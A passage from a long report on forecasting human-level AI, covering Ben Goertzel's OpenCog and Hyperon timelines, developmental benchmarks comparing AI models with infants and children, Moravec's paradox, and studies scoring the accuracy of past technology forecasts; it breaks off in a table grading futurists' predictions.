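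This finding counts against a giant crash program, but it does not test Goertzel's proposal. Even the mistyped figure of $1 billion was a hundred times the annual budget he later called ample. Several respondents wanted modest sums spread across groups with different approaches, which is close to his plan for a hundred teams. The survey had no question about how far modest funding would move the dates, and a small field with few paid positions could gain more from its first few million dollars than from the same amount added to many billions.

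A strong majority of the respondents also shared Goertzel's preference for designs that integrate many methods. No single technique on the list, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few. People with these views would probably have spent most of any funding on systems like his.

They agreed less on whether the result would be good. Four of the 21 put the chance of a harmful outcome above 60%, regardless of whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first machine to pass the Turing test. If those four were right, a faster program would probably bring the harm sooner.

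A simpler survey two years later had similar results. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that the writer James Barrat and Goertzel emailed attendees of the 2011 conference and got 60 replies from more than 200 registrations. Nearly half expected AGI, however they defined it, before 2030. The agreement shows that opinion in this small community was stable, but both surveys drew on people keen enough on AGI to attend a conference about it.

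### OpenCog

Goertzel's own attempt to combine many methods became OpenCog, an open-source project he launched in 2008 with a design that grew out of Novamente's. The New Atlantis noted that when he described the approach in 2009, he listed several kinds of memory, including those for skills, episodes, sensations and facts, and wanted to put them all in one knowledge base where nodes and links could grow.

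In this design, each node stands for a thing or an idea, and each link stands for a relation between nodes. Several programs read the same network and add to it. One reasons with logic and probabilities. Another imitates evolution by making random changes to short pieces of code and keeping the versions that work best. A third selects which parts of the network the computer should focus on.

Goertzel called the intended result "cognitive synergy", meaning that each method helps the others when they get stuck. Suppose a simulated dog has to fetch a ball that has rolled out of sight. The logic program could draw thousands of conclusions from what the dog knows, so the attention program limits it to facts connected with the ball. The logic program then concludes that the ball is probably behind the sofa, but the dog has no routine for getting around furniture. The evolutionary program tries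 variations on walking and turning until one works, then stores it in the network for the logic program to use next time.

If synergy worked on large problems, it would limit the combinatorial explosion that made earlier general-purpose programs fail. But nobody can check this until most of the system exists. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 appeal for collaborators, Goertzel concedes that such a design has many parts and that the big gain in intelligence comes only when they all work together. A funder who sees little intelligence after five years cannot tell whether the design is sound but unfinished, or wrong.

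OpenCog's roadmap nevertheless scheduled "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. Around 2010, Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that his design could produce human-level AGI in about three to ten years, given adequate funding. Others on the project were more cautious. One developer put the chance of success within a decade at about 12%, and a colleague in Hong Kong thought the work was unlikely to need more than 20 years if it was funded. A critic objected that the plan could succeed only if a program simple enough to write with existing software tools could be a general intelligence, and if this team had the right idea of how to write it. He thought each condition was improbable and the two together extremely improbable.

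One of the milestone's own developers gave it a 12% chance, which makes it closer to a best case than to a forecast, but a reader of the roadmap would not have known this. Goertzel also took part in a broader effort to find practical ways to measure progress toward AGI, presented in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012).

### After the dates passed

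Novamente's five-year timeline ended around 2012, and the ten-year timeline from the original talk ended in 2016. In 2014, the same year as Goertzel's book, Goertzel and Yu's paper *From here to AGI* still described AGI designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". The 2020 and 2021 dates passed as well. Most of the progress in those years came from large neural networks, an approach Goertzel's essay had dismissed.

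Goertzel replies that adequate funding never came. As far as he could recall, he had always stated his projections in terms of what his work could achieve with enough money. His earlier company Webmind had been well funded only briefly, and Novamente and OpenCog never had been. The reply is fair for the early years but weaker after 2017, when he founded SingularityNET, which builds decentralised infrastructure for AI. That December, SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. This would have covered more than three years at the rate he had called ample, although SingularityNET also had to build a marketplace for AI services.

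Goertzel said he would still think the work about as worthwhile if his time estimate were wrong by a factor of five. A factor of ten would make him hesitate, and he might turn to brain scanning or quantum hardware. Ten times his estimate is 30 to 100 years, counted from whenever adequate funding begins, so no result by 2026 could have shown an error that large.

Hindsight gives some support to his belief that a determined effort could have sped up progress. In 2009 a $500 graphics card could perform about 2 × 10^12 operations a second. Spending $10 million, one year of Goertzel's larger budget, would have bought 20,000 cards with a combined peak speed of 4 × 10^16 operations a second, enough in principle to do GPT-3's training in 87 days. Because the cards had little memory and slow connections, they might have run at a tenth of that speed and taken more than two years, and the machines to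 hold them would have cost extra. There was also enough text, since in 2006 Google had published word statistics from a trillion words of web pages.

By 2009, the computing power that DARPA had lacked in 1983 was nearly within reach of a medium-sized project. But researchers did not know that a network like GPT-3 was worth building, and its design dates from 2017. GPT-3 was also well short of human level, so building it early would have achieved one step toward that goal perhaps eight years sooner.

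This favours a hundred teams over a dozen people. Goertzel's dozen would probably have shared his low opinion of neural networks, while a fund that deliberately backed a hundred different approaches would likely have included a few teams working on them.

### Hyperon and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the successor that Goertzel and his colleagues are building to OpenCog. It keeps OpenCog's core theories but has a new design "from the ground up", intended to make it easier to use and able to run on a much larger scale. Robotics and Automation News reports that SingularityNET and its partners released an early version, Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1, at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025. In a statement from ASI Alliance, the group of organisations that Goertzel heads, he said that the knowledge store and its programming language were now extremely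 fast, but that "there is still work to be done". By spring 2026 the infrastructure was in what he called an early but scalable form, and his colleagues were still building the full mind on top of it.

Goertzel has since given a different kind of date. In January 2026, he wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) that a breakthrough that year was possible but not probable, and that his best guess was 2027–28. That spring he wrote that human-level AGI could emerge in as little as 12 to 18 months or easily take 36 to 48.

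| Forecast made | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016, for the Singularity | A concerted effort |
| 2007 | About 2012 | Enough money for Novamente, and everything going right |
| 2007 | 2020 | Concerted funding for computer science methods |
| About 2010 | 2013 to 2020 | Adequate funding for OpenCog |
| January 2026 | 2027–28 | None |
| Spring 2026 | 2027 to 2030 | None |

Goertzel's recent forecasts will be easier to check than his early ones, because they predict what the whole field will do with the money it already has rather than what a funder could buy. In the debate with Shapira, he said that progress was basically on the track Kurzweil had laid out in 2005, with human-level AI in 2029. He said he had agreed with that date at the time and had disagreed mainly about what would follow. Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expected it sooner because a human-level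 machine would improve itself quickly. He also thought nobody had foreseen the order in which machines would acquire their abilities.

Goertzel still doubts that larger language models will be enough for human-level AI. In a spring 2026 post, he argued that progress had flattened over the last two generations of models, with ten times the training compute only about doubling benchmark performance. He wants systems that have lasting memory and can inspect their own reasoning steps. A reader commented that coding agents already do something similar when they write a program, run it and examine the output. Goertzel's own team has moved partway toward language models with OmegaClaw, an agent that combines one with Hyperon's memory and logic.

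The claim that progress had flattened looked doubtful within months. AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. Developers change their methods as well as the size of their models, so this score does not settle whether scaling alone would reach human level. In January Goertzel had also predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems. By September OpenAI had put forward an AI-generated solution to one of these, Navier–Stokes. A few months earlier, Goertzel had still been recruiting investors and researchers for OpenBGI, the organisation he is setting up to deploy Hyperon.

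## Baby-level before adult-level: the developmental route and its results

Goertzel hoped to raise a program in a virtual world, following a line of plans that goes back to Turing's child machine. Proponents of these plans expected AI to reach the baby level first. Children pick up a wide range of skills from little instruction, so a machine that learned as they do might go on to learn adult skills without someone programming each one. Psychologists have also spent a century working out what children can do at each age, so a project that follows childhood has a ready-made series of tests.

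Nils Nilsson argued for this route in a 2005 essay, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He reasoned that a human-level AI could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted to build an "educable" system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than automate the jobs one at a time. It would start with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", including the ability to learn. That phrase doesn't specify how much engineers must build in, and Turing's version was hard to use as a forecast for the same reason.

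Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Forecasters can track this fraction, but it would also rise if engineers automated jobs one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone has built an educable machine.

### The 2012 roadmap

Adams and colleagues, a group of twelve that included Goertzel, based their roadmap on a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. AI researchers had not agreed on a starting point or a destination, so the group took both from human development, starting at birth and ending at adulthood.

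One axis follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. In the first two years, infants learn to perceive, move and search for hidden objects. From two to six, they can picture and name things but cannot yet combine these ideas consistently. From six to adolescence, they master basic logic and number, and after that they learn to reason about hypothetical events. The other axis follows the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people. It starts with speech that turns into silent thought, continues with tasks children can manage only with help, and ends with tools inherited from their culture, such as books and calculators.

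The group placed seven scenarios on this map, with Nilsson's employment test at the far corner.

| Scenario | What the machine must do | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Pass the reading tests that schools give to children | Language models can do this |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film, or describe a film in words | Models trained on text, pictures and video do much of it |
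| School | Learn from textbooks in a real high-school class and get on with the other students | Language models do the academic part; the social part is largely untested |
| Video games | Learn unfamiliar games from the screen, sound and controls | Game-playing networks and language models have done parts of it |
| Preschool | Play, talk and build as a young child does, as a robot or in a virtual world | Language models handle many of the questions; robots lag well behind |
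| Coffee | Enter a strange house, find the kitchen and make coffee | Robots have done separate parts |
| Employment | Learn most of the jobs people do for pay | Not met, mainly because of physical work |

The preschool scenario includes a standard test of whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong. Ben puts a ball in the red box while Sam watches, then moves it to the blue box after Sam leaves. The machine must say where Sam thinks the ball is. Michal Kosinski of Stanford reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of text versions of such problems, about as many as six-year-olds do. The psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes, such as making the container transparent, could make an earlier model fail, so a correct answer may come from familiarity with the story.

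The coffee scenario comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that a week of practice in various homes would prepare most ten-year-olds for the test. They also thought it would be hard to cheat, because the easiest way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

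Although the map follows childhood development, the group did not ask researchers to build abilities in that order. They noted that researchers who build robots or neural networks tend to start with perception and movement, while those who work with logic tend to start with language. In the school scenario, they let the machine skip perception altogether, with hidden staff describing the classroom to it in symbols if necessary. Language models later skipped perception in much the same way, by learning from text in which people had already described the world.

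The roadmap sets no dates. Adams and colleagues suggested that doing well in half of the listed areas of competence would be very substantial progress, and that the creators of a machine that reached 90% could claim to be "almost there". This assumes that the last tenth is no harder than the rest. The results in the table suggest that it is harder, because language models have largely met the scenarios that need no body, but not the others.

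### Programs that followed infants

DARPA, which had funded the Strategic Computing Initiative, returned to the problem of common sense in 2018, when it announced a program called Machine Common Sense. One group of teams tried to build systems that learn from experience about objects, places and other agents, as infants do. The program tested these systems against milestones psychologists had established for children from birth to 18 months. The tests covered predicting what will happen next, learning something new from experience, and solving a problem, such as finding an object that has gone behind a screen. Another group worked on answering common-sense questions with knowledge taken from the web.

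The program's work on infant-level abilities produced uneven results. Psychologists and AI researchers at New York University, working under the program, made simple animations in which a shape repeatedly moves toward one of two objects. Infants of about 11 months expect the shape to keep pursuing the same object, even after the objects change places. The team reported in 2023 that the predictions of neural networks trained on thousands of similar animations did not match the infants' expectations. The program did better with movement. In 2021, researchers it supported at Berkeley and elsewhere presented a four-legged robot, trained only in simulation, that adjusted its walk within a fraction of a second when the ground or its load changed. This was a real advance, but it covered only one of the many skills an 18-month-old has.

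A smaller experiment tested how much a simple network can learn from ordinary childhood experience. Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University trained the network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, at intervals between the ages of six months and about two years. The footage covered roughly 1% of his waking hours. One part of the network processed video frames, and another processed the words adults said. Training made the network's representations of a frame and a phrase more similar if the two had occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they had not.

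The researchers then gave the network a word and four pictures from the child's world. It chose the right picture 62% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. A much larger system, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%. So a network can learn to connect some nouns with objects from a child's own experience, without any built-in knowledge of language. But its task was much easier than a toddler's, because it received the speech as written words and did not have to pick them out of sound. Its score also fell to 35% when it saw unfamiliar pictures of common objects.

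Robots have gone less far along this route. The best-known platform is iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, which European laboratories developed from 2004 to study how infants learn to reach, grasp and name things. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2023), a survey of the approach, concludes that such projects have typically stopped before what it calls the Toddler Barrier. The paper places this barrier at about two years of age in one passage, before speech becomes fluent, and at about three in another. It places a later Reading Barrier at about six, when children begin to read to learn.

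Stefik and Price use the example of a toddler to show how much comes before the first barrier. The boy sees his father approach a closet with his arms full of parcels, leaves his blocks, runs over and opens the door. He has to recognise that his father wants to put the parcels inside, would drop some if he freed a hand, and could use help. A robot that stops short of this stage is hard to teach, because it can neither follow an explanation nor work out what its teacher is trying to do.

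Stefik and Price wrote a position paper and did not count projects systematically, but their description fits the infant programs above. It fits language models much less well. These models learned from human writing without going through a toddler stage, so the Toddler Barrier did not keep them from more advanced skills. Stefik and Price reply that the models resemble "pedantic children who have book knowledge but lack real experience", and that without such experience they cannot judge which information to trust. That may explain some of the models' mistakes, but it was not a reason to expect adult-level skills to come later than toddler-level ones.

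### Surprise at an impossible event

Psychologists cannot ask a baby what it expects, so they measure how long it looks. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. They then placed a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the box, and sometimes it swung all the way down as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they had already grown bored with that movement. The researchers inferred that the infants knew the box was still there behind the screen.

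Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, turned this method into a test for AI. One scene shows a silver ball rolling down a path. The test makers filmed four versions of it with a simulator:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |
| Clear path | Possible | Impossible |

Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model that flags any change of direction as unlikely will be right half the time, the same as guessing. The main test has 253 such scenes covering four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move without jumps, and do not pass through one another.

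The test makers measured surprise in video-prediction models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2. The model converts the part of the video it has seen into a long list of numbers that represents the scene. From this it predicts the list for the next part, and then compares its prediction with the list it gets from the real footage:

surprise = distance between the predicted representation and the actual one

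The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video than for the matching possible one. Chatbots can't be tested this way, so Bordes and colleagues asked each one whether the events in a video were plausible, and reported its best run. Three people also judged each video, after seeing ten examples that were all possible, and the majority's answer was used.

An earlier model, V-JEPA, had raised hopes for this approach. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) that it scored 98% on an older and simpler set of scenes, where guessing scores 50%. It did well after training on 1,289 hours of video, roughly as long as a baby has been awake by five months, and 128 hours were enough to beat chance. On two other sets of scenes, it scored only 66% and 62%. The IntPhys 2 scenes,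 with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden longer, were harder still.

| Who took IntPhys 2 | Date | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2025 | 96% |
| V-JEPA 2, from its surprise | 2025 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in words | 2025 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, asked in words | 2025 | 54% |
| Several video models, read by a trained probe | June 2026 | 55–68% |
| V-JEPA 2, read by a trained probe | November 2026 | 58% |

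A probe is a small program that researchers train on labelled examples to find the answer in a model's internal numbers. The range for June comes from *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), which also found that models built to generate video did about as well as models built to understand it. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), an elaborate probe that compared moments across the video scored 78% with V-JEPA 2, while a simple one scored 41%. All the scores listed in that paper are multiples of 1/51, so each probably rests on about 51 test items, and a few lucky answers could change a score by several points.

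Good results from a probe would show that a model contains the information, but not that its surprise is higher for physically impossible events. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this with videos of a falling ball. In half of the videos the ball falls toward a solid platform, where it should stop, and in the other half toward a gap, which it should fall through. In both settings, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher on average when the ball stopped, which is correct for the gap but wrong for the platform. The model was apparently reacting to the change of motion. When the researchers used a single surprise threshold to classify videos as impossible, it wrongly rejected about 69% of the possible ones.

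There is a similar doubt about the infant results, since a baby might stare for reasons unrelated to physics. Psychologists try to rule this out by letting babies get used to the display first, but they still argue about how much they can infer from long looks. By about the age of one, most children also search for hidden toys, which is further evidence that they understand objects. Researchers have much less evidence of this kind about video models.

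### Tests for older children

Until mid-2026, the gap looked just as wide on puzzles from books for young children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 picture puzzles that need very little language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shadow that matches a shape. In January, the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. Six-year-olds in a pilot study scored about 20 points higher than the model. On one of the line-following tasks, people scored 89.5% and Gemini 13.2%. *KidVis* (2026) found a similar gap on other basic visual tasks. GPT-5 scored 67% and children aged six and seven scored 95%, though only three children took part.

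Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 and reported BabyVision scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Kimi, 2026). These models could write and run short programs while they worked, for example to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. Chen and colleagues did not describe any such tool, so some of the gain may come from the programs rather than better sight. The difference hardly matters to someone who just needs the puzzle solved, but it matters more for a robot that has to catch a falling cup, because it has no time to write a program.

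AI models do less well on Piaget's best-known test. A child watches someone pour water from one glass into another of a different shape and says whether the amount has changed. Young children often think that a taller column means more water, and most get it right by about seven. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, filmed 192 such scenes with liquid, coins, straws and modelling dough. They added a control for each scene in which the amount does change, and gave the test to 112 models that take both pictures and text.

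The models scored between about 20% and 69%, where guessing among the three answers would average 33%. Six adults averaged 98%. Models that did better on the original scenes tended to do worse on the controls, because they usually answered that nothing had changed. They also tended to give that answer when the researchers removed the useful pictures, so they had probably learned the expected answer from text. When Luo and colleagues gave credit only if a model got both a scene and its control right, 82 of the 112 models scored under 10%.

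BabyVision shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. But the control scenes reveal a failure that doesn't show up in an ordinary accuracy score. A model can learn from text that pouring doesn't change the amount of water, and still fail to detect the change when someone spills half of it.

### Kitchens and video games

Household robots have improved at the skills the coffee test requires, but one part at a time. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence put a wheeled robot with two arms into homes that were not in its training data, which included recordings from about a hundred other places. The robot cleared dishes, put laundry in a basket and wiped up spills, though it did not always succeed. That November the company reported that a later model had made espresso for 13 hours without a break. The robot had practised with that equipment, so the demonstration did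 not test whether it could make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

Products for the home were less independent. When 1X, a Norwegian-American firm, began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned for a human operator to guide the robot remotely through chores it did not know. In a contest at the end of that year, robots in a simulated home attempted 50 long household tasks, and the winning entry earned 26% of the available credit. These results show that the robots of 2025 were far from matching a ten-year-old with a week's practice, though robot makers have had another year since then.

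Machines have come much closer in video games. DeepMind's 2015 game player learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone, and did at least three-quarters as well as a professional tester on more than half of them. It needed the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play per game, about 456 times the tester's roughly two hours of practice. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero had passed the typical human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, so a better method closed this gap in learning speed.

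Longer games were harder. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a game many ten-year-olds have completed. It took 813 hours, and about half that on a second attempt with better supporting software, while a typical player needs fewer than 30. Slow replies accounted for some of the time, but Gemini also got lost and repeated itself. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 are the strongest evidence of progress since then, because players have to work out the rules themselves. However, the ARC-AGI-3 environments are small puzzles that wait for each move, and a ten-year-old can also learn a new game that demands quick reactions.

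### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and badly, which makes their performance easier for a machine to match.

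This explanation fits the early programs well but fits later results less well. Seeing and walking are both ancient skills, yet neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs soon after researchers had millions of labelled pictures, and four-legged robots now learn to walk from large amounts of practice in simulation. The amount of usable data seems to explain more than the age of the skill does. Machines learn fast when people have already recorded the necessary data or a simulator can easily generate it.

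Language models had the best supply of training material. They learn by predicting the next word in text written mostly by educated adults. That text contains a great deal about law, medicine and programming but very little about how hard to grip a wet cup. Developers then trained the models further on problems whose answers a computer can check, which are abundant in mathematics and software. Language models moved on to expert work, including proofs of open problems in mathematics, while video models were still making mistakes about how balls and platforms behave.

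Anyone who planned to reach the baby level first would therefore have expected this expert work later than it came. People can just as easily expect household robots too soon. A child who can do university mathematics can certainly make coffee, and people tend to assume the same of a machine that passes the exam.

### What is missing, and whether it matters

Several prominent researchers still think machines lack something babies have, although they disagree about what it is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know, whereas children experiment to find out new things. One of her group's tests was to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is associated with drawing, but the teapot has a round base to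 trace. Most young children chose the teapot, and the language models of 2023 did so less often.

The mathematical proofs count against the claim that these models can only pass on existing knowledge. But a computer can check a proof. Gopnik's argument is stronger for discoveries that depend on choosing a physical experiment and noticing an unexpected result.

Joshua Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the missing part is structure. In a 2017 paper with Brenden Lake and others, he argued that infants begin with something like a video game engine, which represents objects and agents and simulates what they will do next. A program with such structure needs few examples because it already represents the world as made up of objects. Garrido and colleagues object that V-JEPA detected violations of physics without a built-in concept of an object. Their evidence comes largely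 from the older test. The falling-ball experiment weakens their case, but it doesn't show that building in objects would work better in a cluttered kitchen.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, is a co-author of the V-JEPA work and so disagrees with Tenenbaum about built-in structure. He thinks the missing part is a model of the world learned mainly from video. In 2024 he remarked that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He supports his view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

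16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as all the text that trains a large language model. The comparison overstates the importance of visual data, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and because children who are blind from birth grow into intelligent adults without any of it. They do learn from touch and movement, which text also lacks. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) makes a related argument against relying on video alone. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, so there is now a funded program based on his view.

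Other people think that the gap is closing, and the rise in BabyVision scores supports them, at least for still pictures. Still others think that the gap doesn't matter much. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came close to this view in a 2024 essay. The powerful AI he described has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and might design better ones. On this view, an AI that can reason like a scientist would change the world even if it couldn't do everyday physical tasks itself, and adult-level AI would come first and then help to build the baby-level kind.

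Defining human-level AI as the range of *intellectual* work that an adult can do favours Amodei here, because much of that work happens at a desk, but it does not settle how quickly the rest would follow. Robots have to practise on real objects in real time, however clever their designer, but many of them can practise at once. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would collect 16,000 hours of experience, as much as LeCun's four-year-old, in less than two days. Gopnik, Tenenbaum and LeCun doubt that the robots could learn as much from it as the child did.

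## How well past predictions of technology and AI turned out

Scientists and engineers have expected some technologies too early and others too late. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards realised that if some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release energy on a large scale. In December 1942, nine years after the speech, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

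Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. Firing protons at atoms uses far more energy than it releases, because nearly all the protons miss. The essayist Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often mistakenly dismiss a technology after showing that one route to it is unlikely to work, even though it needs only one route that does.

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Few people knew more about the problem, yet the brothers flew two years later. Wilbur recalled the prediction in a 1908 speech in Paris and said he had avoided making predictions ever since.

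Forecasts of fusion power have instead been too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would learn to release energy from controlled fusion within two decades. No laboratory got more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than it had delivered to the fuel until December 2022, and even then the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction released. American planners were more careful in 1976, when they made a separate forecast for each level of funding. They expected a demonstration power plant by about 1990 with maximum effort, and none with the lowest budget. From the mid-1980s, actual budgets were below even the lowest level.

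People retell stories of failed predictions because the failures were so bad, so the stories can't show how often experts are wrong. Ten famous blunders could come from twenty predictions or from twenty thousand. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) describes most arguments on the subject as purely anecdotal, with optimists listing prescient forecasts and sceptics listing failures. Estimating an error rate requires choosing a set of forecasts before knowing the results and then scoring all of them.

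### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own subjects than other people, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

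A list from 1967 did about as well. In their book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale. About 45 of the hundred counted as successes, meaning that their average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

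Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean they expected nearly all the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. He allows that they may have meant something weaker, but even on that reading they expected more successes than they got.

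The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field reached 50%. Albright suggested that by 1967 these technologies already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which made long-range forecasts possible. The economist Kay (1998), discussing the same book in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, argued that anyone who had extended the recent pace of change in transport, materials or medicines from 1966 would have predicted far more than happened. Only in electronics would they have predicted too little. Trend forecasters in 1967 therefore needed to know which trends would last, and they could not learn this from the curves alone.

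### How accuracy falls with distance

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became part of Bryce, ran a larger series of reviews, beginning with about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. It counted a forecast as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

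*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the predicted date was mattered. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Forecasts gathered from experts had the largest number of events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

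According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the firm extended the review in 2012 by extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checking 1,055 of them. Extrapolations of numerical trends were again more accurate than opinions, and short-term forecasts were again more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight methods did better than a theoretical random guess.

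Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, analysed 423 of them from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and *Limits to Growth*. Trend analysis beat expert opinion here too, but forecasts of more than twenty years were no less accurate than forecasts of ten. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, because the earlier drop in accuracy came between forecasts of up to ten years and longer ones. The scoring rule also becomes more lenient for longer forecasts. An event that arrives five years late counts as a failure for a ten-year forecast, which allows an error of three years, but as a success for a twenty-year forecast, which allows six. Under this rule, one would expect a steady success rate if the typical error, in years, grew in proportion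 to the length of the forecast.

Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts, and the rest may have been more or less accurate. Open Philanthropy found it difficult to learn from the results and was not convinced by the comparison with random guesses that Mullins and the earlier reviewers used. A success rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how difficult the forecasts were.

Military forecasts appear to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works published or prepared in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A technology counted as available if any country had a tested system, a company sold it, or someone was using it, even experimentally.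 The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather and handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons, armour and vehicles.

The 76% and the 14% come from different tests. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for anything that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived fifteen years early, while the Tauri Group's reviewers required it to arrive near the predicted date. The military score also leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted. Some of the forecasts came from the Army's own planning project, whose staff may have helped make them come true by funding the work. That would be a flaw in a study of pure foresight, but a plan is meant to help bring about what it describes.

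### Two verdicts on futurists

In 2022 two writers reviewed past predictions by people known for thinking about the distant future and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. A research firm, Arb, collected predictions from about a third of their non-fiction and graded each for accuracy and difficulty. The table covers predictions about events at least thirty years ahead.

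| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, excluding ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

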